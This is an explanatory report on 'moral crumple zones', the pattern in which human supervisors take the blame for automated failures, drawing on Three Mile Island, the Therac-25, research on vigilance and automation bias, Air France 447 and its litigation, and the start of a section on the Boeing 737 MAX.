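# Moral crumple zones: when human supervisors take the blame for automated failures

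## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a human role whose holder takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over what the system did. This person is usually the operator at the controls or console when the system acts, but can also be a supervisor, meaning anyone whose job is to watch a machine and step in when it errs. Airline pilots, control-room staff and the backup drivers of self-driving cars all do this kind of work.

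The term comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who describes cases in which responsibility is "misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over an automated system's behaviour (Elish, 2019). She presented an early version of the argument at a conference in 2015 and posted *Moral Crumple Zones* as a preprint (Elish, 2016) before publishing the revised paper in a journal in 2019.

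The crumple zone at the front of a car folds in a collision, absorbing force to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. People continue to see the machine as sound and the operator as its faulty part. Elish adds that this can happen by accident or by intention.

"Control" and "responsibility" can each mean several things, so this report defines them more precisely. Nominal control is formal authority to intervene without the time, information or means to do so effectively. Real control is that authority with all three. Responsibility can take the form of blame, which is public or moral condemnation; liability, which is a legal duty to pay or be punished; or sanction, which is discipline by an employer or a military service. A person can face one of these without the others. For example, newspapers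 can condemn someone who is never charged, and an employer can dismiss someone over an accident that the public never hears about.

Elish does not offer a checklist, but her definition contains three conditions, and a case can meet some of them without the others:

- The person had limited control over the failure.
- Blame settled on that person.
- The technology, or the people who made it, came out largely unblemished.

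### Three Mile Island

Elish's first case is the accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The station's second reactor had been operating commercially for three months when part of its core melted. Walker's history *Three Mile Island* (2004) ranks the accident as the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

A reactor of this type has two separate loops of water. Water in the primary loop picks up heat as it passes through the core and carries it to the steam generators. There it runs through thousands of small tubes and heats the water in the secondary loop, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. Water has to keep moving through both loops. If the primary water cannot carry heat away, the core overheats and eventually melts.

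At four in the morning, two maintenance workers were trying to clear a clogged pipe in the equipment that purified the secondary water, and they accidentally cut off the whole secondary supply. As designed, the automation shut down the reactor and turbine and started backup pumps within seconds. But workers had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, so the backup water could not get through. Meanwhile, a relief valve had opened to let pressure out of the reactor, as intended, but then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it.

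The operators could not see this because, according to Elish's reconstruction, no gauge directly showed how much cooling water they had. They had to infer it from a separate tank linked to the pressure monitoring, and that tank stayed full throughout. The alarms were little help either. A shift supervisor later testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 of them lit. The operators concluded that the system held too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automation had started. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

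The first public explanation was human error. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May carried a similar headline and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. That summer, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, reported that the equipment and emergency procedures would have prevented the serious consequences if the operators had let them work. Time's *Human error is to blame* drily noted that the report would be "some comfort" to the people who design and build reactors.

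President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October. It found that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. It attributed the operators' actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room, and organisations that had failed to learn from earlier incidents. It traced these shortcomings to the utility, its suppliers and the NRC, and concluded that with so many of them in place, an accident like this one was eventually inevitable. The headlines were not false, but they covered only the part of the explanation that concerned the operators.

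The accident largely fits the part of the definition about control. The operators had formal authority over the pumps, which was enough to make matters much worse, but they lacked the information to make them better. However, the NRC investigators found, in Time's summary, that the operators had refused to believe instruments showing the core getting dangerously hot. Some correct information did reach them, then, and a stricter judge could credit them with more control than Elish does. The 52 standing alarms weaken this objection somewhat, since people who work among permanent warnings learn to discount them.

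The operators still bore the blame twenty years later, when the journalist Mike Gray said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if they had not intervened.

It is much less clear whether the technology came out unblemished. The reactor's designers could take comfort from the NRC staff report. But in its film for visitors, the utility blamed equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures, and a House of Representatives committee criticised the NRC in the same season for weak leadership on emergency planning. Blaming the operators protected the equipment's reputation for some months, but it did not protect nuclear power, and Elish herself says that the accident profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry.

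### A case where the pattern did not form

Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account. The machine's predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits that stopped the beam if something was out of place. In the Therac-25, AECL left much of that protection to software.

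In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray in a prescription when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected the letter and moved through the remaining fields. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and its software could miss a correction completed within that time. The screen showed that the beam was ready. She switched it on, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. The manual did not explain the message, and she pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did. The patient was in a shielded room, the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she did not know that the first attempt had already burned him. He died five months later. Simulations later put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against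 a prescription of 180.

The Therac-25 overdoses may be the clearest case of operators having only nominal control. An operator involved in one of them testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Yet blame went to the machine and its maker, AECL. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective on 2 May 1986, patients sued AECL, and in June a *New York Times* headline attributed a fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake".

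Elish gives several reasons for the difference, including timing. She thinks moral crumple zones form immediately after a highly publicised accident, whereas the Therac-25 story broke slowly, "nearly two years" after the first overdose. Leveson and Turner's chronology puts the first overdose on 3 June 1985, which makes the gap about one year. Her point still holds, because the regulator had reached its finding before that headline appeared.

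She also argues that the Therac-25 operators could learn that something was wrong only from patients' complaints, while the operators at Three Mile Island knew there was a malfunction. This distinction looks weaker, because the Therac-25 displayed malfunction messages constantly. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 on some days, and operators had stopped taking them seriously. Their situation was rather similar to that in the Three Mile Island control room, where 52 alarms were always lit.

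Her remaining reason seems the best one. The Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended, and people could prove it. After a second patient was burned at Tyler in April, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to retrace her keystrokes until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL then reproduced a similar fault on its own machine. It is hard to blame the operator for a fault that appears on demand with no patient in the room. At Three Mile Island, the corresponding faults lay in the control room's layout and management's habits, which nobody could demonstrate so quickly.

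Leveson and Turner's account suggests another reason why AECL did not blame the operators. For months the company denied that there had been any overdose, so there was no blame for the operators to absorb. In February 1986 its technical support supervisor wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused a patient's injury. Staff there even X-rayed her heating pad in search of a cause.

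Leveson later pointed out in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents. What we know of AECL's conduct comes largely from lawsuits and regulators' files, so some caution is needed. Still, the case shows that limited control alone does not produce a moral crumple zone.

### Scapegoats, gaps and many hands

A moral crumple zone is easy to confuse with scapegoating, which usually means that someone picks a victim in order to escape blame. Elish means her term to describe something more structural. At Three Mile Island, nobody had to single out the operators for blame. The plant's design made them the last people to act, so anyone reconstructing the accident would find them switching off the pumps. The decisions that put them in that position had been made years earlier by several organisations. The two ideas overlap when a company deliberately exploits such an arrangement.

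A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist. A moral crumple zone is a different concept because it concerns whom people actually blame, rather than whom they could fairly blame. The two can occur together. If nobody deserves the blame for an accident but the public wants somebody to bear it, the nearest operator may be blamed. Elish says explicitly that she is describing how operators absorb responsibility in these situations, and she leaves it to others to explain why the gaps arise.

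The "problem of many hands" is one of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in a 1996 article on computing. So many people contribute to a complex system that the responsibility of any key individual becomes obscure. Her example was the Therac-25, whose contributors included programmers and corporate executives. A moral crumple zone instead concentrates responsibility on the operator, but the problem of many hands may well encourage this, because the operator is the one person everybody can name when the designers and managers are hard to identify.

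Calling the blame misplaced assumes that there is a better account of the accident. Elish takes hers from the study of accidents as products of whole systems, a tradition that is still active. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) restates its main claims, that accidents can happen when every component works to specification and that investigators should generally presume operators acted in good faith on the information they had. These claims support Elish's complaint about headlines that blame only "human error", but they also give reason to doubt any account that blames a single party, including the manufacturer. Leveson and Turner, writing about the Therac-25, likewise warn that it is usually a serious mistake to attribute an accident to one cause. Correcting the blame therefore means dividing it according to who controlled what, which may still leave the operator with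 a share.

### Limits of the original paper

Elish examines two accidents at length, Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and more briefly discusses self-driving cars, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. She chose cases that illustrate the idea, so they show that the pattern can occur but not how often it does. Her one counterexample only begins to address that question.

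Her subject is also narrower than the "moral and legal responsibilities" mentioned in her abstract. She studies perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and her evidence consists largely of individual news stories and a documentary, not a systematic sample of the coverage or a survey of what readers believed. She says that legal theories of liability are outside the paper's scope. But she suggests that public ideas of fault may influence accident reports and court decisions, especially where a technology is new and the law unsettled. She also suggests that injured people who think an accident was their own fault may never assert their rights.

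## Why can a human supervisor so often not prevent the failure?

A supervisor of an automated system has to notice when it is going wrong and correct it in time. In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of why automation makes both tasks harder, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person. The rest includes watching the machine, which people do badly, and taking over in an emergency, which was always the hardest part of the job and is now the part they practise least.

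### Long, uneventful watching

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched for brief, occasional signals. In his best-known test, the signal was a clock hand that jumped two steps instead of one. After the first half hour, people missed more of the signals. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of research on it.

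Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the decline, as did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. That matters when assigning blame, because "stay alert" is often the main instruction a supervisor gets.

Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of, or they may lose interest and look away for a while. The last explanation sounds the most like negligence, but if people could simply decide to keep looking, Mackworth's urging should have worked. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still described the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its explanation as an open problem.

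The decline also affects people who supervise cars. Eric Greenlee of Texas Tech University and his colleagues asked people to watch for hazards during a simulated automated drive. Over 40 minutes, the participants' accuracy fell by 7 to 21%, New Atlas reported. Greenlee concluded in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers must stay alert and are clearly not doing so.

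Bainbridge thought it "humanly impossible" for a person to monitor for rare faults and wanted automatic alarms to do it instead. This seems too strong, since people in these experiments got worse at detecting signals but still detected some. Her follow-up question of who would notice if the alarm failed is harder to answer.

### Fading skills and a lost picture

Manual skills decay without use, so Bainbridge argued that an expert operator who has spent years monitoring an automated industrial plant may handle it like a novice when he has to take over. An experienced operator changes the plant's output smoothly by hand with a few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. The operator will probably also have to take over in unusual conditions, because that is when automation tends to need help.

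Knowledge of how the plant works fades in a similar way, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of people who had run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. She inferred this from general findings about memory and skill and did not measure it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, cite newer research on AI-assisted endoscopy suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to the software can become worse at diagnosis without it.

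A supervisor also needs to know what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information. Automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The operators at Three Mile Island had full authority over the plant's pumps but misread the plant's state, and the crew of Air France Flight 447 also became confused in 2009.

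### Late handoffs

A handoff, when automation returns control to a human, may leave a driver only seconds to respond. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants to examine the time between an alert or a visible hazard and the driver's first response, such as braking or steering. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

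Several things changed the result:

- Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average.
- Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over.
- An alert by sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual one, although only a few studies made this comparison.

Drivers also took longer when they had longer, so some of the slow responses came from people who saw no need to hurry.

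Drivers in a real emergency would probably take longer than the 2.72-second average to take over. Only five of the studies used a real car. In 92 of the studies, each participant went through more than one condition, and practice makes people faster. In a later lecture, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) added that averages conceal much slower individuals and that collisions happen among these outliers. They also pointed out that their analysis covered how fast drivers took over, not how well. A driver can brake before understanding what is ahead. According to one earlier review, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds seems adequate.

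### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without adequate checking. Volvo researchers and their colleagues tested how people respond to the machine's silence in three experiments with 106 drivers on a track near Gothenburg, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). The key result concerns 76 of those drivers, whose drives Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

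Each driver sat at the wheel of a car that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a person in the back seat. The car followed another vehicle for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary garbage bag or inflatable car about 60 metres ahead. The driver had roughly three seconds to react, and the test car did not brake or give any warning.

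The researchers had told all the drivers that the system had limits, such as objects in the lane, and that they had to intervene when necessary. Sixty had received classroom training. Drivers who looked away too long or too often got a reminder. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The crash rate was similar whether or not drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and some crashed without touching the wheel. Afterwards, 95% of those who had crashed said they had expected the car to act.

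Pipkorn and colleagues found that only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. However, the researchers asked about trust after the event, and drivers who had just hit a garbage bag may have remembered trusting the car more than they did. The drivers were also on a test track with two staff members in the back seat, so they may have assumed that somebody would keep them safe. Still, trust seems to build quickly on ordinary roads. *Do you trust me?*, a study of drivers' responses when a car makes an evasive manoeuvre by itself, reports that after a couple of hours on public roads most participants did not intervene.

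Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, at the Wharton School, studied what happens when a machine gives a wrong answer. In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting but incorrect solution. Most could consult a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4o, and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and confidently explain the tempting wrong answer to others.

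In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and adopted about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

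The second experiment added a 30-second limit, which lowered accuracy with or without the chatbot. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group. This is a large improvement, but they still accepted most of the errors.

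Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to describe a broad habit of letting the machine do the thinking. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they see as a matter of specific errors. For a supervisor the practical problem is much the same, because either way the error goes through unchecked.

I would not read the 80% figure as an estimate of how often professional supervisors miss errors, though.

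The chatbot made the same errors that people tend to make unaided, which made the errors unusually hard to spot. Nobody had assigned the participants to check it, and those who consulted it may already have been stuck.

### Too many decisions to check

Even an alert, skilled and sceptical supervisor may be unable to prevent a failure if the system acts too fast. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions in real time.

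A supervisor has only nominal control when he doesn't have time to check what he approves. In a hypothetical case, a system sends him 200 recommendations an hour to approve or reject, which gives him 18 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, he can check only 20 of them and has to approve the other 180 more or less on faith.

Suppose ten of the 200 are wrong. If he chooses his 20 at random and checks them perfectly, he will catch one error an hour on average, and none in about one hour out of three. He still signs for all 200, though checking them all would take ten people.

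The supervisor could catch all ten errors if the system reliably flagged a group of 20 recommendations that included them. But only the system's designers can provide that information, and he cannot make up for its absence by trying harder.

Hindsight makes the error look easier for him to prevent than it was. If one of the unchecked recommendations causes harm, an investigator can truthfully say that a three-minute check would have caught the error. This is true of each of the 180 taken separately, but he never had time to check them all.

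### When supervisors do catch failures

Human supervision often works. In the Volvo tests, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object, despite having about three seconds to react and no warning. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), people did visual tasks of various lengths before seeing a road scene. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard ahead. However, they only had to press a button, which is easier than steering around something.

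Having seen the automation fail also helps supervisors step in. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* became more willing to switch off the automation after it had braked harshly. One driver stopped using it for about a month.

In most of these cases, the person still had time to act and either could easily see the failure or had recent evidence that the machine could fail. The benefits of feedback, audible alerts and a second takeover fit the same pattern. But very reliable automation gives people little experience of failure. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

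She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Aviation has adopted some of this approach. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes how pilots learn how automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills.

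Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Where a process can fail within seconds, she thought the response had to be automatic and reliable. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

The threat of blame may not sharpen supervisors' attention as pay did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Participants in that experiment also got immediate feedback on every answer, while supervisors are usually blamed after the accident.

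### Three situations that deserve different blame

A supervisor who failed to intervene may have been unable to. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler, for example, could not have known that the machine was about to burn her patient. It would be unfair to blame her for not preventing that first overdose, even though she was at the controls.

It can also mean that he could have intervened, but the job made a lapse predictable. Each of the Volvo drivers who crashed, for example, could have steered or braked, as most of the others did. But a company that put 1,000 similar drivers through the same test should expect 280 crashes, give or take 100. The company could know this in advance, whereas an individual driver would have little reason to think he would be among them. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) also identifies three patterns of behaviour earlier in the drive that were associated with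 crashing.

In a case like this, the driver may deserve some blame, but so do the people who designed or assigned the job knowing how often it goes wrong. They cannot escape their share by pointing to the instructions, because the Volvo drivers had clear instructions too. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* similarly argues that judgements of culpability should consider what the driver was able to do, since long periods of supervision reduce that ability. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, safety investigators have raised the foreseeability of misuse as well as drivers' overreliance on automation.

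Predictable behaviour can still be blameworthy, as it is when a drunk driver crashes. But the driver chose to drink, while the supervisor's declining attention was caused by the work. This defence is weaker if he knew the risk and could easily have taken a break but chose not to.

Finally, the supervisor can be at fault. Someone with a manageable workload, good information, working alarms and regular breaks might switch off an alarm so that he can sleep. Blaming him is fair because he had real control and gave it up, so he is not in a moral crumple zone. His employer may still share the blame if it knew he did this regularly and ignored it.

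These situations are hard to tell apart after a single accident, because in each of them the record may show only that a person did nothing. The Uber backup driver's inattention in 2018, for example, could be a predictable lapse, her own fault or some of both. The Volvo experiment suggests that investigators could rely less on hindsight by putting other competent people in the same position and counting how many miss the failure. If nearly everyone misses it, the supervisor probably had control in name only. If a quarter do, the design of the job deserves close scrutiny, and if hardly anyone does, it is more plausible that the supervisor was at fault.

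## Who was blamed when automated aircraft crashed?

Airline pilots have more training than most supervisors of automation, and the law gives the pilot in command nearly complete responsibility. The American regulation, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), makes that pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation, with no exception for when the autopilot is flying. The international standard is similar and applies whether or not the pilot in command is handling the controls.

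### Autopilots in court

American courts started hearing lawsuits about autopilots in the 1950s. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) describes several. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulent wake of a jet. The court held the pilot responsible because he had not switched on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner flew into a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had turned off the autopilot by accident because its switch had no guard. The manufacturer, Bendix, won. Its manual included a warning about accidental operation, which the court treated as a kind of guard.

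A pilot could therefore be at fault for leaving the autopilot off, for using it wrongly, or for acting on faulty information it gave him. Manufacturers sometimes lost, as in a case against Piper Aircraft, where an appeals court upheld a verdict for the plaintiff because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned. But crashes usually destroy such evidence, and two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot makers.

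Elish and Hwang discuss only a handful of cases, too few to show how often courts blamed pilots unfairly. In the early cases, the defendant was typically the airline. When an autopilot fault threw an American Airlines plane into a violent manoeuvre and injured a passenger, a California appeals court required the airline to prove that it could not have known of the fault or prevented it. The pilot-in-command rule may direct blame at the pilot, but his employer is generally liable.

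Accident investigators have also tended to blame the pilot. In 1934, both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off. Investigators officially named pilot error as the probable cause, because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. Yet they acknowledged in the same report that the pilot's supervisors had never established how much fuel the aircraft used, and that its fuel gauge did not work properly.

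Crew error was still the official cause of most American airline accidents between 1978 and 1990. Automation was spreading in those years, and Elish accepts that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall. This improvement can raise the share of accidents attributed to pilots. Suppose crews cause 50 accidents out of 100 and mechanical faults cause the rest. If automation then prevents 40 of the mechanical ones, crews cause 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%, without making any more mistakes.

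### Certification and the imagined pilot

Elish argues that the way regulators certify autopilots makes it hard to find anyone but the pilot at fault. They certify the autopilot as a self-contained piece of equipment, which counts as working if the pilot can disengage it and has a specified time to take over when it malfunctions. In 2011, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set this time at three seconds during climb, cruise and descent, and one second during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study supporting either figure. If the plane crashes after the autopilot hands over on these terms, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot can be found at fault.

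The argument needs correcting before it can apply to airliners. The guidance that Elish cites covers small aircraft, so its time limits do not govern an Airbus. Certification does consider what happens after a handoff. An airliner's manufacturer must classify each possible failure by how dangerous it is, which depends partly on how well the manufacturer expects the crew to cope.

Certification in effect assumes that pilots will recognise the problem and find the right procedure. If real pilots do worse, the manufacturer's assumption about them may be at fault, but the accident will still look like pilot error. This version of the argument seems stronger than Elish's own because investigators can test the assumption.

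### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009, with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, which pilots steer by sending commands to computers. Normally the computers block any command that would make the plane stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and a pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

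France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, later reconstructed the flight from its recorders. At about 2:00 Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest. His two copilots were 37 and 32 years old, and the younger one was flying. He had flown 2,936 hours, including 807 on this type of aircraft.

By 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Because the speed readings disagreed, the computers also switched to alternate law, a mode in which they no longer prevented a stall. The younger copilot said, "I have the controls", and pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded twice, briefly.

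Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds. The procedure for this was to hold a suitable nose angle and engine thrust, but neither man called for it. The older copilot noticed they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The younger man lowered the nose somewhat, but the plane kept climbing. The left speed display recovered after 29 seconds.

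At 2:10:51, the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The younger copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. The captain returned at about 2:11:42, when the plane was at around 35,000 feet and descending at 10,000 feet a minute.

Within seconds the warning stopped, although the stall was now far worse. The system was designed to reject measurements of the wing's angle whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and it could not give a warning without a valid angle. When the younger copilot correctly lowered the nose shortly after 2:12:02, the measurements became valid again and the warning resumed. As Elish points out, the alarm sounded because he had done something right. The recordings end at 2:14:28 with the nose still pointing 16 degrees upwards, and everyone on board died.

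The BEA's list of causes includes the copilot's inappropriate inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall or apply the airspeed procedure. It also includes reasons for these errors. The copilots had never practised either the procedure or flying by hand at high altitude, and they received no clear message that the airspeed measurements disagreed. Investigators also found that other crews had repeatedly failed to apply the same procedure, and that nobody had recognised this as a problem.

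This makes it hard to say how much control the pilots had. They had the authority to save the plane and, for about a minute, enough correct information to do it. The BEA thought the older copilot's instructions to descend would have been enough in the short term if his colleague had followed them. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings landed safely, though they often didn't follow the procedure. But the industry's training and displays had left these pilots poorly equipped for the emergency in which control would pass from the automation to them. It is fairest to say that they had some real control, but much less than their formal authority implied.

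### How the blame moved

The BEA published its final report on 5 July 2012. CNN ran the headline "Final Air France crash report says pilots failed to react swiftly" and mentioned the known problem with the probes in the second half of its story. Elish considers this typical of American coverage. She contrasts it with a 1986 newspaper article in which an expert promised that an earlier Airbus's computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

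As at Three Mile Island, the coverage was accurate but selective. CNN's phrase about a "total loss of cognitive control" came from the BEA. Blame fell heavily on the pilots in 2012, but not on them alone. In the trade press, AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) began with the iced probes and then described the inappropriate control inputs. An AP investigation had also found that Airbus had known since at least 2002 about problems with this type of probe.

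French law allows prosecutors to charge companies with involuntary manslaughter, and the case against Airbus and Air France took nearly 17 years to reach a conviction. The case nearly ended earlier. According to a chronology from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the Paris Court of Appeal, investigating judges dismissed it in August 2019, but an appeal chamber overruled them in May 2021 and sent the companies to trial. The trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023.

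The trial court found that the companies had made errors of "imprudence" but found "no indisputable link of causality" between these and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Bir (2026) reported for the Turkish agency Anadolu that the acquittal cleared them of criminal but not civil liability.

Prosecutors had asked the trial court to acquit, but they appealed ten days after the acquittal. After a second trial in late 2025, the Court of Appeal convicted both companies on 21 May 2026. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

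The court's summary of its findings, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), identifies four faults by Airbus:

- After earlier incidents in which all three probes failed, it did not add a cockpit message explaining the cause in the first seconds.
- It had not introduced its later stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It classified the loss of airspeed as "major" rather than "hazardous", so the European regulator did not order corrective action.
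- It was slow to pass on what it knew to airlines.

Air France was at fault for inadequate training and for responding poorly to its own crews, who had repeatedly encountered the problem in 2008 and 2009. Airlines rely on crews to report incidents, usually through systems that promise not to punish honest mistakes, but the reports do little good if nobody acts on them.

The court found that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. This was the judges' answer to the companies' main defence, that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash. If better training or a clearer message would have led the crew to react correctly, their errors are part of the causal chain from the company's negligence to the deaths and do not break it.

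The BEA's 2012 report had already noted most of the underlying facts, including the missing cockpit message, the lack of training and the doubtful assumptions behind the "major" classification. European rules forbid treating safety recommendations as a presumption of blame or liability, so the courts had to decide whether these shortcomings amounted to negligence.

The judges went further than they needed to. AFP quotes them as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", and Madec said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". Yet AFP also reports that the court did not rule out pilot errors. The court's experts thought the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. That supports the case for better training, but it also means the pilots could still have saved the aircraft after the captain came back. The companies could be mainly responsible even if the crew shared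 some of the blame.

French law also treats companies more strictly than people when their negligence contributes indirectly to a death. Ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company, while an individual must have committed a more serious fault. The conviction does not imply that any manager at Airbus or Air France would have been guilty, and prosecutors did not put one on trial. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son and heads a Brazilian victims' association, told AP that he wanted to see executives go to prison.

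Airbus and Air France each received the maximum fine of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person killed. Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) equates the fine to a few minutes of either company's revenue. The damage to their reputations probably matters more than the fine.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews only points of law. Airbus argues in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions. The company does not mention that prosecutors asked for a conviction in November 2025. The convictions are not final while the appeals are pending, and the appeals could take years.

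A similar case has since ended the same way in a trial court. In 2014, an airliner operated by the Spanish company Swiftair for Air Algérie crashed in the Sahel, killing all 116 people on board. The BEA found that ice had probably blocked pressure sensors on the engines, and that the automatic throttle had then held the thrust too low. The crew had not switched on the engines' ice protection and reacted late as the plane slowed and stalled. In September 2026, a Paris court convicted Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter and fined it €225,000, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reported.

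Flight 447 partly meets the moral crumple zone's condition of limited control. It met the condition about blame in much of the 2012 coverage, though it does so less clearly now. The third condition, that the technology came out unblemished, is the hardest to support. Airbus and Air France had already begun replacing the probes, with the first aircraft modified on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. Regulators later changed the rules on airspeed sensors and pilot training.

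The pilots had allies that many operators lack. Their union joined the case as a civil party and says it had always rejected holding them solely responsible (SNPL, 2026). Families pursued the companies for 17 years. Searchers also spent almost two years finding the recorders, 3,900 metres down. But the pilots had died in the crash, so blame could harm their reputations but not send them to prison, and they could not benefit from the judgment that cleared them.

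### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crews in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had even less information. The MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS operated while the pilots were flying by hand.

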